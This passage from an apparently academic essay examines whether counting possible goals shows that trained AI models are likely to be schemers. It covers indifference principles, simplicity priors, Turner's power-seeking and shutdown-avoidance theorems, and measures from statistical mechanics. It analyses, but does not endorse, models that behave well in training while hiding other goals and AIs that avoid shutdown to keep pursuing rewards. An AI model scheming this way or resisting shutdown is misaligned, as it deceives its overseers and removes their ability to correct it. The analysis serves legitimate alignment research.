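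Belrose and Pope also argue that even an explicit objective may be a poor guide to behavior. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many plans, estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If the system considers enough plans, it will find ones that exploit quirks of the estimate, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than blackmail administrators to prevent lawsuits.

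This is a good reason not to infer an AI's behavior from the label on one of its parts. But the estimate still explains much of what the hospital system does. If engineers replaced it with an estimate of cost, the system would choose different plans. An internal objective can therefore cause behavior without being a good summary of it.

Belrose and Pope's most general argument starts from their claim that any real difference between goals shows up in some possible behavior, which they take as a sign that behavior is more basic than goals. They grant that the argument isn't conclusive. A thermostat is a counterexample, because changing its setting always changes when the heating would come on, yet the setting explains the heating and not the other way round.

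Some AI systems may therefore have goals that explain their behavior, and Belrose does not deny that some will be well described as having goals. But goal realism alone does not justify counting goals, because something also explains what is in the goal slot, just as the marble explains the state of the lamp.

Huemer imagines scientists creating a conscious brain and putting it in one of 4 million possible physical states, of which 100,000 are painful, 50,000 are pleasant and the rest are neutral. He thinks we should spread probability evenly over the physical states, which gives pain a probability of 2.5 percent, rather than over the three kinds of feeling, which would give it 33 percent. By the same reasoning, we should spread probability evenly over the possible settings of a network's weights rather than over the goals that depend on them.

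The training data, the training procedure and the starting weights in turn explain the final weights. Suppose developers repeat a training process from 1,000 different random starting points, and 20 of the runs produce schemers. If we spread probability evenly over the starting points, the probability of a schemer is 2 percent, even if 997 of the 1,000 goals that lead to high reward are schemers' goals. This answer is sensible, but we can calculate it only if we know which starting points lead to which goals.

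Goal reductionism doesn't make behavior the right thing to count either. Huemer discusses a similar question about laws of nature. If laws only summarize events, as followers of David Hume believe, then events are more basic than laws, and Huemer's rule gives every sequence of events equal probability. The past is then no evidence about the future. After a hundred black ravens, the next raven is as likely to be white as black, if those are the only options. Huemer takes this as a reason to reject the Humean view. Counting behaviors fails in the same way for the addition network, because the answers it learned would be no evidence about its other answers. So we should apply the rule to the weights or whatever explains them, rather than to goals or behaviors.

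It is less clear which level to stop at. Huemer suggests using the most basic level we know about and revising our probabilities if we discover a deeper one. He accepts that this revision would not be ordinary Bayesian updating. Someone who switched from counting goals to counting weights could therefore drastically change their probability of scheming without observing any AI system.

### Objections to the rule

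Finding the right level may not be enough. Smithson argues in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism* that a single level can have several partitions, and that Huemer's rule doesn't choose between them.

Huemer wants to show that we can learn from experience. Suppose a process always produces either A or B, with an unknown but fixed chance of A. The chance explains the results, so he spreads probability evenly over its possible values. If the first i results are all A, the probability that the next one is A is (i + 1)/(i + 2), which is 99 percent after 98 results.

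Smithson adds a rival hypothesis, that the chance of A is fixed until now and zero from now on. The two hypotheses fit the results so far equally well, and both are about the laws governing the process, so neither is more basic. If they start with equal probabilities, the probability of another A approaches 1/2 instead of 1 as the results accumulate. Huemer has a more general argument that allows for changing chances, but Smithson points out that it lumps together all the alternatives to a fixed chance and assumes they predict the past results badly.

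The rival hypothesis has a counterpart in AI. "Collect coins" and "collect coins until training ends, then make paperclips" predict the same behavior throughout training. Both are goals, so if we should count possibilities at the level of goals, Huemer's rule gives us no reason to weight the first more heavily.

Smithson's other objection concerns the kinds of law there might be. Huemer gives a probability of 1/3 each to laws being deterministic, probabilistic, and mere summaries of events. But we could first ask whether laws are mere summaries and give each answer a probability of 1/2, which would leave 1/4 each for deterministic and probabilistic laws. This is the same problem as choosing between "schemer or not" and Carlsmith's four kinds of model. A version of it also arises when counting weight settings, since the two 16-bit number formats give different distributions over the same weights.

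Gallow (2022), in *Indifference to anti-Humean chances*, argues that people can't both spread probability evenly over all the possibilities and match their beliefs to the chances if they think, as Huemer does, that chances are more than summaries of what happens. For example, a coin with a 90 percent chance of landing heads could still land either way. Spreading probability evenly over the two results gives heads a probability of 50 percent, while matching the chance gives 90 percent.

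Gallow discusses weaker forms of indifference that avoid the conflict. Huemer's derivation has this weaker form, unlike a uniform distribution over goals, because he spreads probability evenly over the possible chances and then lets each chance determine the probabilities of the results. If training has some objective chance of producing a schemer, we should spread our uncertainty over what that chance might be, and we can't learn how to do that by counting the goals a schemer could have.

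### From random bits to simple goals

A different proposal gives simpler goals more weight. If the shortest program that specifies a goal in a chosen programming language is k bits long, the goal gets a weight of 2^-k, so each extra bit halves the weight. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff used this idea to assign probabilities to scientific hypotheses.

Hubinger pointed out that these weights follow from indifference over bits. Suppose we write a program by tossing a coin for each bit and stop as soon as the program is complete. The probability of writing any particular program of k bits is 2^-k. If no complete program is the beginning of another, the probabilities of all the programs add up to at most 1. We can therefore give a positive weight to every goal on an endless list, which equal weights could not do. (A goal's total probability is the sum over all the programs that specify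 it, but this is at most a constant factor larger than the weight of its shortest program.)

Counting gives the same result. Among all 40-bit strings, 1,024 begin with a given 30-bit program, because the program leaves 10 bits free, while only one begins with a given 40-bit program. The shorter program therefore has 1,024 times the weight.

In the discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes described counting and simplicity as two sides of the same coin. The counting argument is that "the goal is aardvark", "the goal is abacus" and so on form a much longer list than "the goal is helpfulness". The simplicity argument is that "the goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness". A program could end there and use whatever bits come next in memory as its goal.

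We can illustrate Byrnes's example with invented numbers. Suppose the words "the goal is" take 20 bits and specifying any one of 1,024 possible goals takes another 10. Each complete goal then has a weight of 2^-30, and all of them together have a weight of 2^-20, the same as a 20-bit program that leaves the goal open.

Weighting by simplicity solves the splitting problem from the earlier table of partitions. If a goal takes 20 bits to specify, and choosing one of its 1,024 variants takes another 10, the variants together get the same weight as the original goal, so listing them separately doesn't make that kind of goal more probable.

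Weighting by simplicity also avoids the absurd prediction about addition. A short program can add any two numbers, while most of the functions that fit the 992 training problems need an enormous table of unrelated answers. The philosopher Schwarz makes the same point about ravens in *Simplicity and indifference*. Suppose there are 1,000 ravens, each either black or white, and we have seen 100, all black. If every remaining combination of colors is equally likely, the probability that all the ravens are black is 1 in 2^900. The ravens we have seen are evidence about the rest only if we favor some combinations over others, and "all black" is much simpler than most.

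Schwarz concludes that anyone who bases induction on simplicity in this way should accept a restricted principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to fully specific hypotheses that are equally simple. Under this principle, goals get equal weight only if their shortest programs have the same length.

### What counting adds

Zack Davis, another participant in the discussion, asked what counting contributes once we weight goals by simplicity. Your lottery ticket will probably lose because most tickets lose, but this inference requires every ticket to have the same chance. Suppose instead that a biased coin has landed heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Nearly all the possible guesses about its bias are wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is close to 60 percent. A defender of counting replied that we can multiply the number of possibilities by their relative probabilities.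 Davis thought it would be confusing to call every correct calculation of this kind a counting argument.

Davis's question has a fairly exact answer in the earlier invented example, where schemers had 997 of the 1,000 goals that lead to high reward. That is about 332 times as many goals as non-schemers had, an advantage worth about 8.4 bits of simplicity. If each schemer's goal takes 9 bits more to specify than each non-schemer's goal, the probability of a schemer falls from 99.7 percent to 39 percent. If it takes 20 bits more, the probability is about 0.03 percent. The number of goals therefore still affects the probability, but a modest difference in their length can outweigh it.

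Davis also wondered why training wouldn't favor the simplest goal that fits. Davis described an experiment in which an AI trained on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin to random places in about 2 percent of training episodes fixed the problem, even though an astronomical number of strange goals would still have fitted the training.

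Byrnes answered that if the AI is a schemer, every goal fits the training, because the AI will give the right answers in order to achieve its goal later. He added that "pick a goal at random" is itself a simple instruction, and that the simplest goal would probably be a bad one anyway. But he didn't think the agents in that video game could scheme, and he agreed that if we rule out scheming for other reasons, counting provides negligible evidence of danger.

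The two also had different kinds of simplicity in mind. Solomonoff's weights depend only on a program's length, not on how long it takes to run. Davis assumed that networks also favor programs that run quickly. That would give schemers less weight, since deception requires extra computation to keep track of both the truth and the false story. Byrnes agreed about the direction of this effect but thought it might be tiny. Whether to penalize running time, and how heavily, is another choice of measure.

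### The choice of language

The length of a program depends on the language. Suppose goal A takes 30 bits and goal B takes 40, so A has 1,024 times the weight of B. Now define a new language in which the single bit 1 means "pursue goal B" and a leading 0 means "run the rest as a program in the old language". Goal B now takes 1 bit and goal A takes 31, so B has about a billion times the weight of A. The new language can express everything the old one could.

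Belrose and Pope made a related objection to arguments that schemers are likely because their goals can be simple. If we choose a language that gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, then "simple" just means "likely", and our intuitions about simplicity provide no independent evidence. For nearly any distribution over a list of goals, some language has program lengths that reproduce it to within a factor of two, just as any continuous distribution over cubes is uniform under some label.

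A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* proposed choosing an AI's goal by drawing random bit strings, with more weight on shorter ones. The commenter offered odds of about a million to one that the result would not be an AI whose goal was to make anime catgirls. The author replied that the answer is probably undefined because there is no privileged way to encode goals, but conceded that some encodings look weirder than others.

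Schwarz thinks we have to assume that some language is privileged, but admits to not knowing how to define it. One option is a language whose basic terms stand for the properties that are most natural in themselves. The same problem arises outside Solomonoff induction. The philosopher Nelson Goodman defined "grue" to apply to things that people examine before a certain date and find green, and to other things if they are blue. All the emeralds anyone has examined so far are grue as well as green, but nobody expects emeralds first examined after that date to be blue. Schwarz argues that to explain why, we need something objective that favors "green" over "grue". "Coins until training ends, then paperclips" looks complicated for the same reason that "grue" does, and we would need a similar justification for treating it that way.

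The standard reply to worries about language is the invariance theorem. A universal machine is a computer that can run any program, given a suitable translation. Let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program for x on machine U, and K_V(x) its length on machine V. If both machines are universal, then

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

where c is the length of a program that makes U imitate V. The constant c depends on the machines but not on x, and a similar bound holds in the other direction.

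If a file takes 10 million bits to describe, a constant of 100 bits hardly matters. But if goals take 30 or 40 bits, the same constant is larger than the descriptions themselves, and switching machines can change a goal's weight by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30.

The physicist Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010). He reasoned that unnatural machines should be hard for other machines to imitate. If machines imitated each other at random, the proportion of time they spent imitating a given machine might settle to a fixed value, which would measure how natural that machine was. He proved that no such fixed distribution exists for the set of all universal machines, and argued that other attempts to remove the dependence on the choice of machine would fail too. Restricting the set of machines can help, but then we have to justify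 the restriction.

In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg argued that Solomonoff's method doesn't justify a preference for simplicity. He showed that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing a prior over all the hypotheses that a computer can, in a certain sense, represent. On his view, the method's real assumption is that the truth is among those hypotheses, and the apparent preference for simplicity adds nothing to that assumption.

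Defenders of Solomonoff can still point out that people who start with different machines will come to agree if they see enough data. But no computer can calculate Solomonoff's probabilities exactly, and defenders respond to this problem by recommending approximations that a computer can calculate. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2023), the philosopher Sven Neth argued that defenders can't rely on both replies, because these approximations don't always converge as data accumulate.

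Even guaranteed convergence would not settle how much weight to give schemers' goals, because observing training can't help us choose between goals that lead to the same behavior in training. The choice of language would matter less if we knew which language described the preferences of real networks. But Belrose, who has studied those preferences, would be "shocked" if they had anything to do with the length of the shortest program.

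## Counting permutations of a goal

Weighting goals by simplicity requires a measure over the whole goal space, and that measure depends on the language we choose for describing goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues make claims about "most goals" without such a measure. They compare each goal only with rearrangements of itself, and prove that some choices are best under most of the rearrangements, whichever goal we start from. Their theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, so we would need further work to tell whether the method could support a claim about scheming.

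### Orbits

A permutation of outcomes reassigns a goal's values among the outcomes. If a goal gives coins a value of 10, cupcakes 5 and paperclips 0, then swapping coins and paperclips produces a goal that gives paperclips 10 and coins 0. The orbit of a goal is the set of all goals that permutations can produce from it, including the goal itself. With three outcomes and three different values, an orbit has six members.

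*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to reward functions that give a number to each state of a finite environment. Suppose an AI can take action a or action b. After either action it could follow many different policies, and under each policy it visits the states with certain frequencies. The possibilities after a contain a copy of those after b if swapping some pairs of states turns every pattern of visits available after b into one available after a. Roughly speaking, a lets the AI do everything that b does, but in different states, and perhaps more.

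Suppose this condition holds, and the AI can reach the states involved only by taking one of these two actions. The theorem is that in every orbit

(number of reward functions for which a is optimal and b is not) ≥ (number for which b is optimal and a is not).

If a and b are the only actions, at least one of them is always optimal, so a is optimal for at least half the goals in every orbit, counting ties. Turner and colleagues prove a similar theorem for AIs that maximize their long-run average reward, which depends only on the states where they end up.

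The restriction on how the AI can reach the states matters. In an example from the same paper, one action lets the AI reach any of three end states, while another lets it reach only two of them. If the rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, the action that leaves more options open is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour unless the AI is heading for the third end state.

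### The smallest case

The simplest example has one end state for shutdown and two for continuing. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates it with Pac-Man, in which the player can run into a ghost and die, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. The orbit for rewards of 10, 5 and 0 is as follows.

| Shutdown | End state A | End state B | Best choice |
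|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shut down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Continue |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Continue |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Continue |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Continue |

Continuing is best in four of the six permutations, and the same is true for any three distinct rewards. This is because swapping the rewards for shutdown and A turns any reward function that makes shutdown best into one that makes continuing best. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many make continuing best as make shutdown best. Swapping the rewards for shutdown and B instead produces a second set of reward functions that make continuing best. This set doesn't overlap the first, so the ratio is two to one.

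This argument needs no distribution over the values of the rewards. The count is still four out of six if the highest reward is a million instead of 10, or if we replace every reward with its cube. So the cube factory problem doesn't arise for reward values. It also doesn't matter that a reward could be any real number, because we count only within an orbit, and each orbit is finite.

The argument depends on grouping goals by permutation. Infinitely many reward functions favor shutdown and infinitely many favor continuing, so we could also sort them into groups of three in which two favor shutdown and one favors continuing. That grouping would be contrived, whereas permutations are a natural choice if the end states are interchangeable.

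### How many ways are there to shut down?

The argument also depends on how we list the end states. Suppose a robot can shut down with its arm raised, level or lowered, and we count these as three end states. With the two ways of continuing, there are now five end states. By symmetry, each has the highest reward in a fifth of the permutations, so shutdown is best in 3/5 of them. The three ways of shutting down contain a relabelled copy of the two ways of continuing, so the theorem now favors shutdown.

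Thorstad (2024) makes this point with a larger example in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an AI can move around in but never leave. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the AI could do elsewhere, and most permutations favor entering it.

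Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with a dilemma. They could reply that a sophisticated AI would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and would value them similarly. But then we can no longer predict what the AI will do by counting states, which the original argument about shutdown relied on. Or they could accept that most AIs would enter Dreamland, in which case developers have an easy way to make AIs harmless.

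A defender could correctly point out that an AI that keeps running in the real world can bring about vastly more outcomes than a robot can by choosing how to hold its arm. This makes the result for shutdown less sensitive to small changes in the list. But many of those outcomes are also near-duplicates. To discount the near-duplicates in Dreamland but not these, we would need to know which differences the AI cares about.

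### From most permutations to a probability

Continuing is best in four of the six permutations. To infer that the AI will continue with probability 2/3, we must assume that the six permutations are equally likely. This applies the principle of indifference again, this time to permutations of a goal instead of to goals in general. Suppose, as an invented example, that training is ten times as likely to produce each of the two permutations that favor shutdown as each of the other four. The theorem would still be true, but the probability of continuing would be 4/24, or about 17 percent.

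Turner and colleagues acknowledge that "most" gives every member of an orbit equal weight, although some may be more likely in practice. They write that without prior information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favor seeking power under the theorem's conditions. But they point out that we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, although this may be hard to do.

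Thorstad calls the underlying problem designer neutrality. The theorem assumes almost nothing about the people who build the AI, so it can't be used to predict what is likely to happen given the choices they will actually make. He distinguishes two readings of the claim about most permutations. It might describe how a particular AI will behave, but an AI acts on the goal it has, so the permutations of that goal are irrelevant to its behavior. Or it might mean that the designers or the environment could easily have been different enough to give the AI a permuted goal. This would be relevant, but the theorem provides no evidence for it.

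He illustrates the gap with the example of someone who could help, mug, insult or murder an old lady. If a moral person gives these four acts different values, 18 of the 24 permutations of those values give a harmful act the highest value, but nobody would infer from this that a moral person will probably harm her.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) offers some evidence that designers do influence what AIs value. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked if it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understands what people want, but a model hiding other goals would have given the same answer.

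Designer neutrality is a stronger objection to the argument about shutdown than to the strict counting argument for scheming. The strict counting argument concerns goals that all earn the same reward, so designers can't use reward to choose between them. They can still influence which of those goals emerges, for instance through the data they use.

Another difficulty in going from "most" to "probably" is that, as Turner and colleagues point out, majorities for separate comparisons need not overlap. If two claims each hold for 51 percent of an orbit, both may hold together for as little as 2 percent. An argument with several steps, each true of most permutations, could therefore have a conclusion that is true of very few.

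### Agents that don't optimize

Real AIs rarely find the best possible policy, but Turner and Tadepalli show that the result doesn't require them to. They consider any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and chooses between two sets of outcomes, A and B. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if permuting the parameter can turn a choice of A into a choice of B. Suppose that n permutations do this for every parameter that leads to A, and that all the permuted parameters are different. Then at least n times as many members of each orbit lead to B as lead to A. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2.

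The result covers some very unintelligent procedures. A player that picks one of the three end states at random survives two times out of three, whatever the rewards are. But the result doesn't apply to a player that always runs into the ghost, because that player isn't retargetable. A learning algorithm that can't reach the outcomes in B isn't retargetable either. For example, an early deep-learning system called DQN never learned to leave the first room of the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing the rewards could not make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable.

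In the same game, the result depends heavily on what we permute. The player has five possible first moves. If we permute the rewards for these moves, each is best in a fifth of the permutations, so most favor a move other than climbing down the ladder. Now suppose the player will die unless it climbs down. If we permute the rewards for the final outcomes instead, most permutations favor survival, and therefore climbing down. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over single actions as less worrying and less useful in practice. That is a sensible reason to permute outcomes, but it comes from knowledge of how useful AIs make decisions, not from the symmetry.

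### Goals that fit the training

The strict counting argument is about goals that survive selection for reward, whereas these theorems cover all permutations of a goal. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) partly close this gap. They define the training-compatible goal set as the reward functions for which the AI's behavior in training was optimal. They then permute only the rewards for states that the AI never visited in training. Those rewards did not affect its behavior in training, so the permuted goals are still compatible with it.

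Suppose the trained AI arrives in a new situation where it can shut down or continue but cannot reach any state from its training. Krakovna and Kramar assume that rewards are never negative, that the AI collects the reward for shutdown only once, and that it can return to some other states repeatedly. If it cares enough about the future, returning to any of n such states will be worth more than that state's reward for a single visit. For any goal that leads the AI to shut down, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any of these n states then makes it avoid shutdown. At least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals therefore lead the AI to avoid shutdown, which is at least 90 percent when n is nine.

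Shutdown is at a disadvantage here even before we count any permutations. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, staying forever in a state worth 2 points per step is worth 20 in total, which beats a single reward of 10 for shutting down. The assumption that rewards are never negative also matters. An AI that lost a point at every step, wherever it was, would prefer to shut down at once.

To get a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training selects a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set, one of several simplifications they hope others will relax. No uniform distribution exists if rewards have no upper limit, but this is easy to fix because the proof only requires the permutations within each orbit to be equally likely.

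Giving those permutations equal weight is harder to defend. One of Krakovna and Kramar's examples is the video game in which the AI learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. "Go right" is a rule that connects the levels the AI has seen with those it hasn't. Shuffling the rewards for all the unseen states nearly always destroys this connection, leaving a goal that fits the training perfectly but values an arbitrary assortment of states elsewhere. The addition network could have learned similarly arbitrary answers, but it learned to add, and the AI in the game learned to go right. This is some evidence that training is not equally likely to produce each of these permutations.

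### Comparing one orbit with another

Even if all the permutations within an orbit were equally likely, we would sometimes need to know how probable each orbit is. Tarsney, whose model of random goals also gives permutations equal probability, offers an example with ten possible outcomes. One option lets the AI rule out an outcome of its choice and makes the other nine equally likely. A second option lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

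An AI that is happy with every outcome except one prefers to rule that one out, which gives it an expected value of 1 instead of 11/12. An AI that wants only one outcome prefers to make that one more likely, which gives it 1/4 instead of 1/9. Permuting the outcomes doesn't change either preference. So every AI whose goal is in one orbit prefers the first option, every AI whose goal is in the other prefers the second, and we can't say which option an AI is more likely to choose without a distribution over orbits. Tarsney uses this example to prove that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose.

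Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the idea that AIs with most goals would seek power, but that the idea will often be of little use for prediction. It is more useful if an AI has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome makes almost any goal easier to achieve. He also says that even a 50 percent chance of the first superintelligent AI seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry. But that 50 percent would have to be a real probability, not the share of goals in an orbit that lead to power-seeking, and he doesn't argue that the goals of real AIs will be anything like random.

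Turner himself is harsher, and has since described both of his papers as irrelevant counting arguments. He regrets the thousands of hours he spent on power-seeking theorems. He thinks reward is a tool for adjusting a network's weights, and that we have no good reason to expect the network to pursue it. He also thinks we learn practically nothing about which function training will find by counting functions. He considers it more appropriate to count settings of the weights, but nobody understands those settings well enough to do it. He still likes the mathematics, and thinks the retargetability result is informative about agents that choose actions for their outcomes. This reading seems right to me, since the theorems show what follows if an AI has a certain kind of goal, but not how it would come to have one.

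### What would we permute for scheming?

A model might avoid shutdown without scheming, for example to collect more coins before the episode ends, with no interest in what happens later. To get an orbit result about scheming, we would need permutations that turn each non-schemer's goal into one or more schemers' goals, all of which still lead to high reward in training.

The obvious candidates are permutations of what happens after the episode. If a schemer wants paperclips, we can permute its goal so that it wants staples or tiles instead, and it will still perform well in training as long as scheming is a good strategy for all three. But a model that doesn't care what happens after the episode values all these outcomes equally, so permuting them leaves its goal unchanged. The three schemers' goals therefore form one orbit, and the non-schemer's goal is alone in another. The theorems compare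 goals only within an orbit, so they don't apply here. We could still say that there are three times as many schemers' goals, but that would be an ordinary count of goals and would have the same problems as any other such count.

We can get both kinds of goal into one orbit by permuting periods of time. If a model wants coins during the episode, swapping the episode with a later period of the same length gives a model that wants coins in that later period and might scheme to get them. The reverse swap often fails, because a schemer that wants paperclips later would become a model that wants paperclips during the episode and neglects the coins. So this kind of permutation does favor schemers.

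How strongly counting permutations favors beyond-episode goals depends on how we divide up time. In the earlier example, an episode lasts 100 hours and goals can extend to 10,000 hours. If we divide this time into periods of 100 hours, one period covers the episode and 99 come after it, so 99 percent of the permutations of the coin goal are beyond-episode goals. If each period instead ends a hundred times later than it begins, there are only two periods, from 1 hour to 100 and from 100 hours to 10,000, and the share is 50 percent. These shares match the ones from uniform distributions over the time horizon and over its logarithm, respectively.

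Treating permutations as equally likely would need no appeal to ignorance if they were permutations of a network's starting weights. Engineers usually draw the starting weights in each layer independently from the same distribution, so all rearrangements of those weights within the layer are equally likely. Suppose that, with the rest of training held fixed, every starting point that led to a non-schemer had n different rearrangements that led to schemers, and shared none of them with any other such starting point. Schemers would then be at least n times as likely as non-schemers. But nobody has found rearrangements like this. The best-understood rearrangements swap two units along with all their connections, which doesn't change what the network does.

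## Measures drawn from physics and from training dynamics

When engineers draw a network's starting weights at random, the probabilities come from a physical process, not from anyone's ignorance. Physicists have been taking measures from processes for longer in statistical mechanics, which explains how gases, liquids and solids behave by the motion of their molecules.

### The Liouville measure

The microstate of a gas is the exact position and momentum of every molecule. Specifying it for n molecules takes 6n numbers, so each microstate is a point in a 6n-dimensional space. A macrostate is something we could observe, such as the gas filling its box evenly, and a vast number of microstates can produce it.

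The Liouville measure is ordinary volume in this space. Liouville's theorem is that if an isolated gas obeys the standard equations of mechanics, any region of microstates keeps the same volume as the molecules move, though its shape may change greatly.

By this measure, the gas fills the box evenly in nearly all microstates. If the molecules don't affect each other's positions, the microstates with all n molecules in the left half take up 2^-n of the volume, or about 10^-30 for a hundred molecules. With a million molecules, the microstates with between 49 and 51 percent of them on the left take up all but about 10^-88 of the volume.

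If someone removes a wall that confines the gas to the left half, nearly all the microstates the gas could be in lead to an even spread, which physicists call equilibrium. There are exceptions because the laws of mechanics also work in reverse. If we reversed the velocity of every molecule in a gas that had just spread out, it would gather in the left half again. The explanation therefore needs a measure to define "nearly all", just as the counting argument does, and there are three main justifications for using this one.

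### Invariance, ergodicity and typicality

The first justification is that the motion preserves the measure. Werndl (2013) argues in *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems* that any measure of how many states there are must be preserved, because the number of states doesn't change as they evolve.

Two of Werndl's examples are rules that move a point around between 0 and 1. The tent map replaces x with 2x if x is below 1/2 and with 2(1 − x) otherwise, and it preserves length. The logistic map replaces x with 4x(1 − x), and instead of length it preserves a measure with density 1/(π√(x(1 − x))), which is higher near the ends. The interval from 0 to 1/4 has 25 percent of the total length and 33 percent of the logistic map's measure.

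The two rules describe the same motion under different labels. If y follows the tent map, then x = sin²(πy/2) follows the logistic map, and the points with x up to 1/4 are those with y up to 1/3. Two people who use different labels will therefore both give this set of points probability 1/3, as long as each uses the measure that their own rule preserves. They can agree because both know how the points move, whereas indifference could not produce this kind of agreement about the cube factory.

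Werndl uses the logistic map to criticize the philosopher Itamar Pitowsky's attempt to derive the measure by counting. Pitowsky gave equal weight to all strings of n zeros and ones, let n grow without bound, and read each infinite string as a binary fraction. The resulting measure of an interval is its length. But another way of turning strings into numbers yields the logistic map's measure, and counting strings gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

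But invariance alone doesn't determine a measure. Werndl points out that if nothing ever moves, every measure is invariant. The universe as a whole may also have no suitable invariant measure. *An account of the arrow of time when scale is surplus* (2025) argues that if the universe's overall size makes no physical difference, the natural measures on its possible histories change with time.

Ergodicity would solve the problem of having too many invariant measures, because an ergodic system has only one invariant probability measure with a density. A system is ergodic if, from almost every starting state, the fraction of time it spends in any region approaches that region's share of the measure. Under the logistic map, for example, almost every starting point spends a third of its time below 1/4.

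Even an ergodic system has exceptions. A point that starts at exactly 3/4 stays there under the logistic map, because 4 × 3/4 × 1/4 is 3/4. Such exceptions have measure zero, but only according to the measure we were trying to justify. A more serious problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023), is that statistical mechanics also works for many systems that are not ergodic. The molecules of a solid vibrate around fixed positions and never reach most of the space, and even the ideal gas is not ergodic. *Boltzmann and Gibbs* quotes the philosophers John Earman and Miklós Rédei, who expected ergodic theory to play no more than a "cameo role" in the final explanation.

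Supporters of the typicality approach hold that we can explain why gases spread out by showing that nearly all starting states lead to that result, without treating the measure as a probability. On this approach, the exact measure matters less. Werndl argues that every realistic distribution over starting states will give zero probability to any set of microstates with zero volume, because nobody can prepare a gas precisely enough to single out such a set. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) likewise notes that many other measures would pick out the same behavior as typical. But this agreement is guaranteed only for sets with measure zero or one. Length and the logistic map's measure match on all of those sets, yet the points from 0 to 1/4 make up a quarter of the total by length and a third by the logistic map's measure.

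Critics also object that a system doesn't move toward a region merely because the region is large. Frigg (2009), in *Typicality and the approach to equilibrium in Boltzmannian statistical mechanics*, distinguished three versions of the typicality explanation and rejected two because they ignore how the system moves. If the molecules of a gas never moved, a gas that started in the left half of a box would stay there, even though the equilibrium region would be just as large. Frigg and Werndl (2012), in *Demystifying typicality*, tried to account for the motion by arguing that typical laws of motion for a gas make it ergodic on all but a small part of its states. Their argument relies on a second notion of typicality, which applies to laws and comes from topology. A set can be large in the topological sense and still have measure zero.

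The criticism applies directly to the counting argument. The number of schemers' goals, however large, doesn't move a network toward them, so we need to know what training does.

### The roulette wheel

Some processes give nearly the same probabilities whatever the distribution of their starting conditions, as long as that distribution is reasonably smooth. Deriving probabilities this way is called the method of arbitrary functions, which the French mathematician Henri Poincaré made famous with the example of a roulette wheel.

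Suppose, for example, that a wheel has 36 equal sectors, alternately red and black, and makes between 10 and 20 full turns depending on its initial speed. As the speed increases, the color on which the wheel stops changes 36 times for every extra turn, or about 360 times over the whole range. Suppose also that the croupier favors fast spins, so that the probability density rises steadily from zero at 10 turns to a maximum at 20. In each neighboring pair of sectors, the farther one is then slightly more probable. If the farther one is always black, the differences over all 180 pairs give black a probability of 50.14 percent and red 49.86 percent. If the croupier favors slow spins just as strongly, these figures are reversed.

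Unlike in the cube example, the choice of label hardly matters here. If friction slows the wheel at a constant rate, the probability of red is within 0.05 percentage points of 50 percent whether we assume an even spread over initial speed or over initial energy.

But the 50 percent comes from the equal widths of the red and black sectors, not from our ignorance. If the black sectors were twice as wide as the red ones, black would come up about two thirds of the time. The method also relies on the croupier's imprecision, since a machine that could control the wheel's travel to within a hundredth of a turn could choose the color.

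Training would resemble the wheel if the starting weights that lead to different kinds of goal were finely mixed, so that the same proportion of weights in every small region led to schemers. The exact distribution of starting weights would then hardly matter. But that proportion could be 1 percent or 99 percent, and finding it would be like measuring the wheel's sectors.

Training might instead divide the starting weights into a few large regions. Suppose a single weight x has the loss (x² − 1)², which is lowest at 1 and −1. With small steps, training ends at 1 from any positive start and at −1 from any negative start. If the starting values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, half the runs end at 1. If we move the mean to 1, 84 percent do. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for AI goals. But engineers choose the distribution of starting weights, so we don't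 need a result that holds for every smooth distribution.

### Gradient descent shrinks volumes

Liouville's theorem doesn't apply to gradient descent, which does not preserve volume. Suppose the loss is w²/2 and the step size is 0.1. Each step subtracts 0.1w from the weight w, so it multiplies the distance between any two points by 0.9. After 100 steps, that distance is about 0.00003 of what it was at the start. With ten weights that all behave like this, a region's volume shrinks to about 10^-46 of its original size.

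If gradient descent always converges to a single minimum, the only probability measure its steps preserve puts all the probability on that minimum. If there are many minima with the same loss, gradient descent doesn't move a network that is already at one of them, so every distribution over the minima is invariant, as in Werndl's example in which nothing moves. If a schemer and a model that simply wants coins both get full reward, invariance doesn't determine how much probability to give each.

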